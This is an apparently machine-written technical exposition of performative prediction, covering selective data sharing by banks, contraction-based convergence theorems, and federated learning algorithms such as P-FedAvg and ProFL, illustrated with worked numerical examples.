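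When the decision to share depends only on the label, it changes the odds by the same factor at every $x$. Suppose a bank shares every honest transaction and half of its fraudulent ones. The odds of fraud in the shared data are then half the true odds, so a true risk of 20% appears as 11%, 50% as 33%, and 80% as 67%. These probabilities are too low, but they rank the transactions correctly. A learner that checks only AUROC, which depends on the ranking, would miss the error, and a bank that uses the model only to rank transactions for review would be unaffected by it.

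Numerical outcomes show the general difficulty more clearly. Economists often meet it because the people who appear in their data have selected themselves. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression. Suppose $y = \beta x + u$, where $u$ is everything that $x$ doesn't explain and averages zero at every $x$. Among the selected cases the average outcome is

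$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, s=1] = \beta x + \mathbb{E}[u \mid x, s=1]$$

If selection is unrelated to $u$, the last term is zero and the regression recovers $\beta$. Otherwise the last term generally varies with $x$, and a regression that omits it will attribute some of its effect to $x$. Heckman applied this to the labour supply of women, whose wages are known only if they have jobs. Having children may affect whether a woman takes a job without affecting the wage an employer would offer her, but it can still appear to affect wages in data on working women. A bank that withheld its unexpectedly large losses would bias a model of fraud losses in the same way.

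When a participant chooses what to share based on the model's errors, the selection depends on both features and labels, because both determine whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose a bank shares every transaction that the model classified correctly, but only half of those it got wrong. Take a group of similar transactions, 60% of them fraudulent, that the model wrongly classifies as honest. The fraudulent ones are the errors, so the bank shares only half of them, and fraud makes up just 43% of the group in the pool. A model refitted to this pool will still classify the group as honest. The same happens to any such group whose true fraud rate is below two thirds.

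Sharing errors at a higher rate than correct classifications isn't safe either. If the bank shares all the model's errors and half of its correct classifications, the model can switch back and forth. For example, it may start by classifying a group with 40% fraud as honest, which is the better choice because most of the group's transactions are honest. Fraud then makes up 57% of this group in the pool, so the next model classifies the group as fraud. The honest transactions are now the errors, so the fraud rate in the pool falls to 25% and the following model classifies the group as honest again. Zadrozny concludes that when selection depends on features and labels together, one can't hope to learn the relation between them from the selected data without additional features that account for the selection.

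### Cases that nobody shares

If every bank with forged invoices sets its sharing probability for them to zero, forged invoices leave the support of the pool. The model will still make predictions for invoices, but it will be extrapolating from other kinds of fraud. If even one bank keeps sharing some forged invoices, they stay in the support, because the pooled formula adds up the participants' contributions. In extreme cases of the "sampling feedback loop" described in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a whole population disappears from the training data.

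A softmax policy gives every partition a nonzero probability of being shared, but in practice that probability can be negligible. If a bank shares a partition with probability 0.001 in each weekly round, it will send it on average about once every 19 years, and the chance that the learner receives nothing from that partition in a given year is about 95%. A bank can also have a flat rule against sharing certain customers' records, in which case the learner never receives them from that bank.

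### A loop with two types of case

Within one round, the learner faces ordinary selection bias, whether or not a model produced the sharing probabilities. With feedback, the next model changes the selection, and even a very small example can produce several different outcomes.

Suppose that every case is of type A or type B and that B makes up 30% of the global distribution. The model is a single number $q$, its estimate of B's share. All participants have the same mix of cases, so only selection can distort the pool. They share B relative to A at a rate equal to the model's odds to the power $k$:

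$$r = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k}$$

If $r$ is one half, for example, they share all their A cases and half their B cases. If $r$ is 2, they share all their B cases and half their A cases. The pooled formula then gives the next estimate, $q' = 0.3r/(0.3r + 0.7)$, which is simpler when written in odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{3}{7}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k}$$

With $L$ for the logarithm of the odds, this becomes

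$$L' = \log\tfrac{3}{7} + kL$$

Hardt derives the same kind of recursion for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes and influence them. The outcomes here stay as they are and the sharing changes, but the algebra is identical. The type plays the role of the label, so this is selection on labels. (A model that made separate predictions for A and B cases would be much less affected, as long as some B cases arrived.)

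The table starts each loop from the correct estimate, 0.30.

| $k$ | How participants treat the type that the model estimates to be rarer | Next three estimates | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Share it at the same rate | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | Stays at 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Share it less | 0.219, 0.185, 0.170 | Settles at 0.155 |
| 1 | Share it much less | 0.155, 0.073, 0.033 | Falls towards 0 |
| −1 | Share it much more | 0.50, 0.30, 0.50 | Alternates |

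With $k = 0.5$, participants respond to the correct estimate by sharing B cases at about 65% of the rate at which they share A cases. The learner then lowers its estimate and participants share still less of B, but each change in the log-odds is half the size of the one before. The log-odds settle at $L = 2\log\tfrac{3}{7}$, which corresponds to a B share of 9/58, or 0.155. Hardt calls the part of the recursion that doesn't depend on the model, here $\log\tfrac{3}{7}$, the "stable signal", and shows that suitably regularized retraining recovers its direction but not necessarily its size. In this example, recovering the direction means only identifying B as the less common type. The settled model does this but puts B's share at about half its true value.

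With $k = 1$, the changes don't shrink. Every round multiplies the odds by 3/7, and no stable estimate exists above zero, because $L = \log\tfrac{3}{7} + L$ has no solution. After ten rounds of retraining, the estimate is about 1 in 11,000. A real pool of 10,000 cases would then have roughly a 40% chance of containing no B cases. If that happened, the estimate and the sharing rate for B would both be exactly zero, and B could never return.

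Participants with $k = -1$ send extra cases of whatever the model estimates to be rare. This distorts the pool whenever the estimate is correct, even though it looks more helpful. When the model correctly estimates B's share as 0.30, they share B at 7/3 the rate of A, so half the pool is B and the estimate moves to 0.50. They then share both types at the same rate, so the next pool is a fair sample and the estimate returns to 0.30. The cycle repeats, and the model is correct every other round.

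This problem arises in all of these loops because participants respond to the estimate rather than to its error. Suppose instead that they knew the true odds, 3/7, and set $r$ to the model's odds divided by 3/7, all to the power $k$. A correct model would then lead to a fair sample, and for $k$ between −1 and 1 the estimate would return to 0.30 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. At $k = 1$, however, every estimate would reproduce itself. A learner that started at 0.10 would receive a pool with exactly 10% B, so its estimate would stay at 0.10.

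A learner in the alternating loop might try training on all the data it has ever received. Suppose its first batch is fair and every batch is the same size. The first two batches contain 30% and 50% B, so the estimate moves to 0.40. Participants respond with a batch that has about 39% B, and the next estimates are 0.397 and 0.396. The alternation stops, but the estimate stays near 0.396, which was already a stable point of the original loop, the one where $L = \tfrac12\log\tfrac{3}{7}$. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that training on mixtures of past datasets has the same stable points as ordinary retraining, though it can converge in cases where ordinary retraining doesn't. Keeping old data can therefore stop the alternation without correcting the estimate. Each new batch now contains 39.6% B, which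 matches the model's estimate, while B's share of the global distribution is still 30%.

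## When does repeated retraining settle on one model?

In the two-type example, the loop with $k = 0.5$ settled because each change in the log-odds was half the size of the one before. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved in 2020 that, more generally, if the data respond weakly enough to the model, each round of retraining shrinks the model's distance to a single stable model by at least a fixed factor.

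### The contraction theorem

Two of the theorem's three conditions concern the loss. It must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in the parameters at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$:

$$\ell(z;\theta') \ge \ell(z;\theta) + \nabla\ell(z;\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

This gives every dataset one best fit and makes the loss rise clearly in every direction away from it. The loss must also be $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or in the example, so a small change to one example can't change its effect on the model by much. Third, the sensitivity of the distribution map must satisfy $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

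Write $G(\theta)$ for the best fit to the data that $\theta$ induces. The theorem's main inequality is

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta')\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

and the proof takes four steps.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ induce are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ apart in Wasserstein distance.
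2. On the data from $\theta'$, the average gradient at $G(\theta')$ is zero, because $G(\theta')$ is the best fit there. Switching to the data from $\theta$ changes that average by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the datasets, so it is now at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$.
3. On the data from $\theta$, strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the best fit $G(\theta)$. A model with such a small gradient must therefore lie within $(\beta\varepsilon/\gamma)\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ of $G(\theta)$.
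4. If $\rho < 1$, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one stable model $\theta_S$, and after $t$ rounds the distance to it is at most $\rho^t$ times the starting distance.

(The second step assumes that the best fit isn't at the edge of the allowed range. The full proof replaces the zero gradient with an inequality to cover that case.)

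The toy fraud example from the first section meets all three conditions. With squared loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. Fraud makes up $0.1 + 0.5\theta$ of the pooled data, which gives a sensitivity of 0.5. The stable model is $\theta = 0.2$, and each round of retraining halves the distance to it, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075. The distance falls below 0.001 after nine rounds. With $\rho = 0.95$, the same reduction could take 112 rounds, or more than two years of weekly retraining, so a loop can meet the theorem's conditions and still settle too slowly for a bank's purposes.

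As Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, changing the units of the parameters doesn't help satisfy the condition, even though sensitivity is measured per unit. Doubling every parameter halves $\varepsilon$, but it also halves the relevant $\gamma/\beta$. A quadratic penalty on large parameters does help, because it raises $\gamma$ without making the gradient any more responsive to the data, though it also pulls the model towards zero.

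### What happens without each condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also gave a counterexample for each of the three conditions. In each counterexample, the outcome $y$ is a single number that depends on the deployed model.

| Missing condition | Loss | Outcome after deploying $\theta$ | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 | $\varepsilon\theta$ | Jumps between −1 and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is |
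| Smoothness | A large multiple of $\max(-1, y\theta)$, plus $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ | $0.1\theta$ | Alternates between 2 and −5 |
| Low sensitivity | $(y-\theta)^2$ | $1+\varepsilon\theta$, with $\varepsilon \ge 1$ | Grows without limit from a start at 0 |

In the first row, a positive model produces positive outcomes. The loss on those outcomes is lowest at the far negative end, so retraining moves the model there. The negative model then produces negative outcomes, and retraining moves it back. A stable model exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Strong convexity mostly speeds up convergence in ordinary supervised learning, but here retraining may not converge without it.

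So no weaker condition on these three constants would work for every problem. A particular loop may still settle without meeting the condition, because $\varepsilon$ measures the strongest response across all possible models, including ones the learner never deploys. Khorsandi and colleagues later proved that the known convergence rates are also tight for learners that train only on the latest data, and that training on older data as well can give faster convergence.

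A simulation in the 2020 paper suggests that repeated retraining can converge even when the condition is not met. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated lender predicted default from ten features using logistic regression with a quadratic penalty. To look less risky, borrowers could change three of these features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each borrower shifted these by $-\varepsilon$ times the model's coefficients, while the true outcomes stayed the same. With the paper's constants, $\gamma/\beta$ was at most 0.027, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was the only tested value below it. Retraining still converged within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ generally, but it diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, the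 models oscillated when $\varepsilon$ was large.

This simulation used real features, but the researchers chose the formula for the response, and every borrower stayed in the data. The simulation provides evidence that the theorem is conservative, but little evidence of how strongly banks would react to a shared model.

### How sensitive is a sharing policy?

For selective sharing, the sensitivity depends on how sharply participants choose. Suppose a bank picks one of two partitions, whose cases follow the distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$. It shares the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa g(\theta)})$, where $g(\theta)$ is the reduction in loss it expects from sharing the first partition instead of the second, and $\kappa$ is how strongly it acts on the difference. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ per unit of change in the model, then

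$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\kappa\, c\,\mathcal{W}(P_1, P_2)$$

because the probability never changes by more than $\kappa/4$ per unit of $g$. With $c = 0.5$ and partitions one unit apart, a bank with $\kappa = 4$ has a sensitivity of at most 0.5. At $\kappa = 40$ the bound is 5, too high for the theorem to guarantee anything under squared loss.

This is a problem for Vijayan and Low's framework, where even a small but persistent advantage eventually makes a bank almost certain to share one partition. As a bank learns what suits it, its response gets closer to a step, a sudden jump with no finite sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo note that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

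The two-type example shows the opposite problem, a well-behaved loop that the theorem does not cover. At the settled estimate, a small change in the estimate moves type B's share of the pool by $k$ times as much, so the local sensitivity is $|k|$. When $k = 0.5$, the sensitivity is below 1 there, but it is 2.0 at an estimate of 0.01 and rises without limit as the estimate approaches zero. The global condition therefore fails, yet retraining converges from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

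Either of two changes makes the argument work. The first is to restrict the learner to estimates between 0.05 and 0.8. Retraining then never leaves this range and the sensitivity stays below 0.86, so the theorem applies. The second is to measure distance in log-odds, because each round of retraining multiplies that distance by exactly $k$. Switching to a nonlinear scale such as log-odds can help in this way, though changing a parameter's units cannot. In a real system, where nobody knows the formula for the response, a low local sensitivity would guarantee convergence only from nearby models.

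Some participants may share the same data whatever the model does, perhaps because of a contract. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, show that if a fraction $u$ of the data doesn't respond to the model, the contraction factor falls from $\rho$ to $(1-u)\rho$. If the other participants react strongly enough to give $\rho = 1.5$, the loop is sure to converge once unresponsive data make up more than a third of the pool. This result requires $u$ to stay fixed, but $u$ can change if participants react by sending less data, because that changes everyone else's share.

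### Limited data and stochastic gradient descent

So far the learner has trained on the whole induced distribution every round. In practice it trains on a sample, so each refit misses the true best fit by some error. For any contraction, errors of at most $\eta$ per round leave the model within $\eta/(1-\rho)$ of the stable model in the long run. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves this for several learners that retrain at once. Errors of 0.01 keep the model within 0.02 when $\rho = 0.5$, but only within 0.2 when $\rho = 0.95$. The fraud may also change for reasons unrelated to the model, which moves the stable model. If the stable model moves 0.01 per round, Lee and Zrnic's one-round bound implies that the retrained model stays within these same distances of it in the long run.

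Many learners don't refit from scratch at all. Stochastic gradient descent takes one example at a time and moves the parameters a small step against that example's gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this also converges when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, even if the learner redeploys the model after every single example. After $T$ examples, the expected squared distance from the stable model is of order

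$$\frac{1}{(\gamma-\varepsilon\beta)^2\,T}$$

Without feedback the denominator would contain $\gamma^2$, so feedback effectively reduces the loss's curvature. For the same accuracy, the leading term of the bound requires four times as many examples at $\rho = 0.5$ as without feedback, and 400 times as many at $\rho = 0.95$. The original guarantee for full retraining on samples was much worse, because the number of examples it required grew exponentially with the number of features.

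Redeploying after every example ("greedy deploy") is rarely practical when each new model prompts banks to reconsider what they share. Under "lazy deploy", the learner takes many steps on data from one deployed model before releasing the next, which comes close to full retraining. If the number of steps grows with the square of the round number, a squared error of 0.0001 takes on the order of 100 deployments and a million examples. Greedy deploy needs on the order of 10,000 of each. (These figures leave out constants, which could be large.)

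The better schedule depends on the strength of the feedback. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiments on estimating an average that rises with the published estimate, greedy deploy did better under weak feedback and lazy deploy did better under strong feedback. In the credit simulator, greedy deploy did better at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. At $\varepsilon = 100$, far outside the theorem's range, lazy deploy did much better with the same number of examples, and it improved further with longer gaps between deployments.

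### Participants who adapt slowly

A bank that adjusts its policy a little after each score sends data that also depend on earlier models. For such data, Brown and colleagues count retraining as settled when it reaches a stable pair: a distribution that stays the same while the model stays in place, and a model that is the best fit to it. Their condition for convergence is

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

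where $\varepsilon$ now limits the response to a change in either the model or the previous data. For squared loss, the limit on $\varepsilon$ drops from 1 to one half. That is why their example with 0.6 in both places grew without limit, although 0.6 would have been safe in a loop without memory.

A single limit for both responses is harsh on participants who are merely slow. Suppose the banks in the fraud example move only a fifth of the way to their new sharing pattern each round. The pool then has a sensitivity of 0.8 to the old pool and 0.1 to the model, and Brown and colleagues' condition fails, since $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. But their argument also works with separate sensitivities, $\varepsilon_d$ to the data and $\varepsilon_\theta$ to the model, and the condition becomes

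$$\varepsilon_d + \varepsilon_\theta\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here the left-hand side is 0.9. The loop still settles at 0.2, but getting within 0.001 takes 55 rounds instead of nine.

A slow response from participants can even help retraining converge. If banks' full response to an estimate $\theta$ made fraud $1 - 1.5\theta$ of the pool, responding fully each round would move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.625, swinging further from the stable value of 0.4 each time. If banks moved only halfway toward that response each round, the estimate would go from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.406 and converge to 0.4.

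Delay alone also does little harm. Brown and colleagues consider $k$ equal groups that respond fully, but to models of different ages. The slowest group responds to the model from $k-1$ rounds earlier. Retraining still converges under the original condition, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, but more slowly. The learner can instead keep each model deployed until every group has responded to it. In a version of the credit simulator with three groups, this took more rounds overall in every setting, but fewer refits at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 25$. Both methods converged at these values, although 25 is more than 900 times the theoretical limit in the original simulation. Accuracy was high long before the parameters stopped changing.

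None of these theorems guarantees that Vijayan and Low's loop will settle, though it may well do so in many cases. Brown and colleagues' theorem requires the influence of old data to shrink by a fixed factor each round while the model stays the same, but the policies of Vijayan and Low's participants keep every early score at full weight.

### Which signals survive strong feedback

Hardt starts from the other end and asks what retraining finds when the model's influence is large. Suppose that after the learner deploys a predictor $h$, the average outcome for a case $x$ is $s(x) + b\,h(x)$, where $s$ is the stable signal and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The learner minimises squared loss plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction. Solving for each $x$ separately gives

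$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the predictions' distance from the fixed point $s/(1+\delta-b)$ by $b/(1+\delta)$, so a large enough penalty makes the loop settle however strong the feedback is. With $b = 2$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With the same $b$ and a penalty of $\delta = 4$, the distance shrinks by 60% each round and every prediction settles at a third of its stable signal. The predictions are then in the right order, although their sizes are wrong. In Hardt's example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually settles on quality.

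The same recursion describes the two-type loop in log-odds, with $k$ in place of $b$. At $k = 1$, that loop lost type B completely. If the learner halved the log-odds after each fit, which corresponds to $\delta = 1$, the loop would settle at the correct share, 0.30. Reaching the correct share is partly luck, because the fixed point equals the stable signal only when $\delta = k$. At $k = 0.5$, the loop would settle at 0.36 with the same halving.

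If only the ranking matters, the learner can instead rescale its predictor to a fixed length after each fit. Hardt proves that, under any positive feedback, the predictor's direction then approaches the signal's unless it starts exactly opposite. The result requires feedback to be equally strong for every case, which seems unlikely when participants choose what to share. For example, if two cases have stable signals of 1.0 and 1.2 and feedback of 0.5 and 0.2, their predictions without a penalty or rescaling settle at 2.0 and 1.5, in the wrong order.

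The learner can also measure uniform feedback from three consecutive models. In the two-type loop with $k = 0.5$, the log-odds are −0.85, −1.27 and −1.48. The second change is half the first, which gives $k$, and the learner can then calculate both the settled estimate and the stable signal without waiting for the loop to settle. This calculation would be wrong if the policy were still changing. The stable signal may also be biased. If banks withheld half their B cases whatever the model did, for example, that shortfall would be part of $s$, and retraining would preserve it.

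Hardt applies the idea to language models that train on a mixture of human text and text from the latest model. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, if 10% of the training text in each round is fresh human text, the gap between the model and the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The share of fresh human text can shrink over time as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite, so a share of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough but $1/t^2$ is not.

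Keeping all the old data makes retraining settle much more slowly. If each round adds a constant amount of text, 10% of it human, the gap falls like $t^{-0.1}$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. If half the added text is human, it takes a hundred times as many.

All these results assume that the fresh data are a fair sample, and selective sharing puts that assumption in doubt. The earlier two-type loop stayed at whatever estimate of B's share it started from. Suppose it started at 0.10, and one participant supplied a tenth of the pool in every round. If that participant's data were a fair sample, with 30% B, the estimate would rise to 0.12, then 0.138, and eventually settle at 0.30. If the data were only 20% B, it would settle at 0.20 instead.

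## What changes when many participants react differently to the same model?

The convergence theorems so far give the data a single sensitivity. In a real pool, one bank might drop its invoice cases after a single bad model while another barely looks at the models it receives. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Federated Learning*, give each participant, or client, its own distribution map $\mathcal{D}_i(\theta)$ with its own sensitivity $\varepsilon_i$. The learner then trains on the mixture

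$$\mathcal{D}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{D}_i(\theta)$$

where $w_i$ is client $i$'s share of all the data. These weights stay fixed. A stable model is the best fit to the mixture it induces, as before. The maps can describe banks whose customers change their habits or banks that change which cases they share.

### How P-FedAvg works

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, P-FedAvg, adapts federated averaging, the standard method in which a server averages models that clients have trained locally.

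1. The server sends out the shared model, and each client starts its own copy $\theta_i$ from it.
2. The client deploys its copy, its data respond, and it draws a fresh example $z_i$ from $\mathcal{D}_i(\theta_i)$.
3. It moves its copy a small step against the gradient, $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_i; z_i)$, and returns to step 2.
4. After $E$ of these local steps, the server averages the copies with weights $w_i$ and sends out the result.

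Between averaging rounds, each client's data respond to the client's own copy instead of the shared model, and this can move the shared model away from the stable one. Suppose two equally weighted clients estimate a mean, with loss $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Client A's data have mean $10 + 0.2\theta$ and client B's have mean $10 + 1.4\theta$. The pooled data have mean $10 + 0.8\theta$, so the stable model is 50. Both clients start there and take two local steps per round with a step size of 0.1. Ignoring noise, A's copy goes to 47 and then 44.24, while B's goes to 53 and then 56.12, so the new average is 50.18. Over many rounds, the shared model ends up at 55, or at about 50.5 if the step size is 0.01.

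The convergence theorem therefore uses step sizes that shrink roughly like $1/t$, which also averages out the noise from random examples. After $t$ steps, the expected squared distance from the stable model is at most of order $1/t$. In a simulation with ten local steps and a constant step size of 0.02, the algorithm failed to converge.

Banks would do better in this respect if they reconsidered what to share only when a new shared model arrived, because their data would then stay the same during the local steps. In the example, A's copy would go to 44.3 and B's to 55.7, which average exactly 50.

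Taking more local steps per round, $E$, reduces communication, but Jin and colleagues' bound on the total number of steps grows roughly like $E^2\log E$. In their simulations, raising $E$ slightly above one helped, but raising it to 50 slowed convergence.

The server doesn't have to wait for every client either. It can draw $K$ clients with probabilities equal to their weights, allowing repeats, and take a plain average of their copies, or it can draw $K$ different clients uniformly and rescale their contributions. The second method also describes a server that uses the first $K$ replies, if reply times are independent and identically distributed across clients. Both methods leave the average update unchanged and only increase its variance. But when the weights are very uneven, uniform draws require such small steps that training may fail.

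### Why the average sensitivity is enough

The proof of the single-learner contraction theorem needs only one change. When the deployed model moves from $\theta'$ to $\theta$, client $i$'s average gradient changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon_i\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. The learner sees the weighted average of these changes, which is at most

$$\sum_i w_i\,\beta\,\varepsilon_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert = \beta\,\bar\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert, \qquad \bar\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

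The rest of the proof is unchanged. Full retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\bar\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so there is exactly one stable model whenever $\bar\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Jin and colleagues give an example that diverges once the average $\bar\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

A very reactive client can therefore be harmless in a large enough group. For example, suppose five equally weighted banks estimate an average with squared loss, for which the limit on average sensitivity is 1. Four have data that average $10 + 0.2\theta$, and the fifth has data that average $10 + 3\theta$. Retraining on the fifth bank alone gives estimates of 10, 40, 130 and so on, growing without bound. The group's average sensitivity is 0.76, so joint retraining settles at about 41.7. If the fifth bank's weight rose from 20% to more than about 29%, the average sensitivity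 would exceed 1 and the loop would diverge.

The model can settle at a value that serves no bank well. At 41.7, the fifth bank's data average 135 and the other banks' data average about 18, so the model is far from both.

The condition can also be stricter than necessary, because sensitivities measure the size of a reaction but not its direction. Jin and colleagues mention two equally weighted clients whose data average $\tfrac12\theta$ and $-\tfrac12\theta$. The average sensitivity is 0.5, but the reactions cancel, so the pooled data always average zero and full retraining reaches the stable model in one round.

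The result also holds without a server. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, Li, Yau and Wai (2022) had already proved the same condition for equally weighted agents that exchange models only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent deploys its model to its own users, takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, then takes a gradient step on the new data. With suitable step sizes, the squared distance between the average model and the stable model falls like $1/t$. The squared disagreement among agents falls faster, like $1/t^2$, so a poorly connected network slows convergence early on but has little effect in the long run.

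They tested this with 25 agents in a ring. The models converged when the average sensitivity was 0.9. An agent with a sensitivity of 1.01 diverged when it trained alone, as did rings with average sensitivities of 1.01, 1.05 and 1.1. In a second simulation, 25 mail servers trained a shared spam filter on real emails while simulated users altered their messages in response. Individual sensitivities ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times the average. The filter converged at averages of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, but its accuracy fell as the average rose.

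### What P-FedAvg's experiments measured

Jin and colleagues' first experiment also used 25 clients that estimated an average. Client $i$'s data followed a normal distribution with mean $m_i + \varepsilon_i\theta$, where $m_i$ is its baseline. The baselines averaged 10 and the sensitivities 0.9. At a stable model, $\theta = 10 + 0.9\theta$, so

$$\theta_S = \frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100$$

Feedback thus multiplied the average baseline by ten. P-FedAvg converged to 100 when all clients took part and when either of two methods was used to draw 20 of them. Drawing uniformly without repeats was slightly faster than the other two options, even though the theoretical bound is best for full participation.

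They then made the clients less alike. Raising the variance of the baselines from 0 to 6 affected convergence less than raising the variance of the sensitivities from 0.1 to 0.6, and they concluded that differences in reactivity are the main factor.

That conclusion needs a caveat about scale. At the stable model, client $i$'s data pull its local copy by

$$m_i + (\varepsilon_i - 1)\times 100$$

for each unit of step size. A variance of 6 in the baselines makes these pulls vary by about 2.4 (one standard deviation), but a variance of 0.6 in the sensitivities makes them vary by about 77. Even the 0.1 that remained during the baseline test makes them vary by about 32, which would have hidden most of the effect of the baselines. The experiment shows that differences in reactivity matter a great deal when feedback is strong. It doesn't show that they matter more than equally large differences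 in the data.

The second experiment used the public credit dataset from the earlier lending simulations, and simulated borrowers altered the same three features. Jin and colleagues split the training data equally among ten clients and drew each client's sensitivity between 0.9 and 1.1. Each client took five local steps per round on batches of four examples, and in the partial schemes five clients took part at a time. Training again converged at similar speeds under all three forms of participation, and larger batches reduced the small differences between them.

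An average sensitivity near 1 is probably far outside the range the theorem covers, as it was in the original version of this simulation, so the result is further evidence that the theory is conservative. It is weak evidence about unequal clients, because every client's sensitivity was within 10% of the middle of the clients' range.

### Aiming for the performatively optimal model

P-FedAvg looks for a stable model. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PROFL*, aim for the performatively optimal one, and they allow some of each client's data to be bad. Their algorithm, ProFL, needs a description of how the data respond. It assumes that client $i$'s data have a density $p(z; f_i(\theta))$ of known form, where $f_i(\theta)$ is a summary such as the mean or the proportion of fraud. The gradient of the client's loss on its induced data then has two parts:

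$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla\ell(\theta;z)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta;z)\left(\frac{df_i}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\!f}\log p(z;f_i(\theta))\right]$$

P-FedAvg follows only the first part, which treats the current data as fixed. The second part measures how the loss changes because the data change. Each client estimates $df_i/d\theta$ by comparing the summaries it observed under several recent models. Clients with little data can send these estimates to the server, which groups similar clients and averages the estimates within each group.

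When banks choose what to share, the second part can do harm. In the toy fraud example, fraud makes up $0.1 + 0.5\theta$ of the pool. At the stable model, 0.2, the first part of the gradient is zero. The second is

$$0.5 \times \left[(1-0.2)^2 - 0.2^2\right] = 0.3$$

because a higher estimate brings in more fraud cases, on which the model has a larger loss. An algorithm that follows the full gradient would therefore keep lowering the estimate until it reached zero, even though the model that ignores fraud has the highest full-population risk.

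Zheng and colleagues model bad data by assuming that a fixed fraction of each client's sample comes from an arbitrary other distribution. Each client computes the gradient of every example, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and discards examples that lie unusually far along it. The client repeats this until the average gradient stops changing much or at most half the examples remain. In a test with 20% of all labels flipped, the filtered gradient had an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for a plain average. The plain average had the lower error when only 5% of labels were flipped. None of the differences was statistically significant over ten runs after correction for multiple comparisons.

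A filter of this kind can't restore cases that a bank never sent, and it might remove similar cases that do arrive. If the model receives only a few forged invoices and handles them badly, their gradients will be large and point in similar directions, much like those of corrupted examples.

ProFL's theorem replaces the requirement that the loss be convex with the assumption that the gradient of the overall loss on induced data can be small only when that loss is close to its minimum. Under this and some smoothness assumptions, ProFL gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on the estimation errors and on how much contamination survives the filter. On a public income-prediction dataset with simulated responses, ProFL's final accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 54.7% for P-FedAvg and 36.7% for ordinary federated averaging trained on the original data. Each accuracy was measured on the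 data that the final model induces, which is the right test for simulated people who alter their features. A test for selective sharing would have to include the cases that participants withheld.

### Two levels of decisions

Sometimes the learner chooses more than the model itself. It might set the strength of a penalty and then fit the model that the penalty implies. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, study such nested problems and give each client two distribution maps. The data for the inner fit respond to the outer choice, with average sensitivity $\bar\varepsilon_d$. The data for judging the outer choice respond to the fitted model, with average sensitivity $\bar\varepsilon_c$. Retraining that solves both levels in full each round converges if

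$$\bar\varepsilon_d\,(a + b\,\bar\varepsilon_c) < \gamma_{\text{out}}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the smoothness and curvature of the losses, and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the outer objective. Because the condition multiplies the two sensitivities, a stronger response at one level leaves less room for the other. If the inner data don't respond at all, the condition holds however strongly the outer data do. The cheaper version, which takes gradient steps, loses this advantage because its condition also contains a separate term for $\bar\varepsilon_c$.

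In a regression simulation with ten clients, full retraining converged when both sensitivities were at most 1 but oscillated at 10. Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, a problem outside the theory because the loss isn't convex. Five of ten clients took part in each round, and the networks were more accurate when training accounted for the simulated responses.

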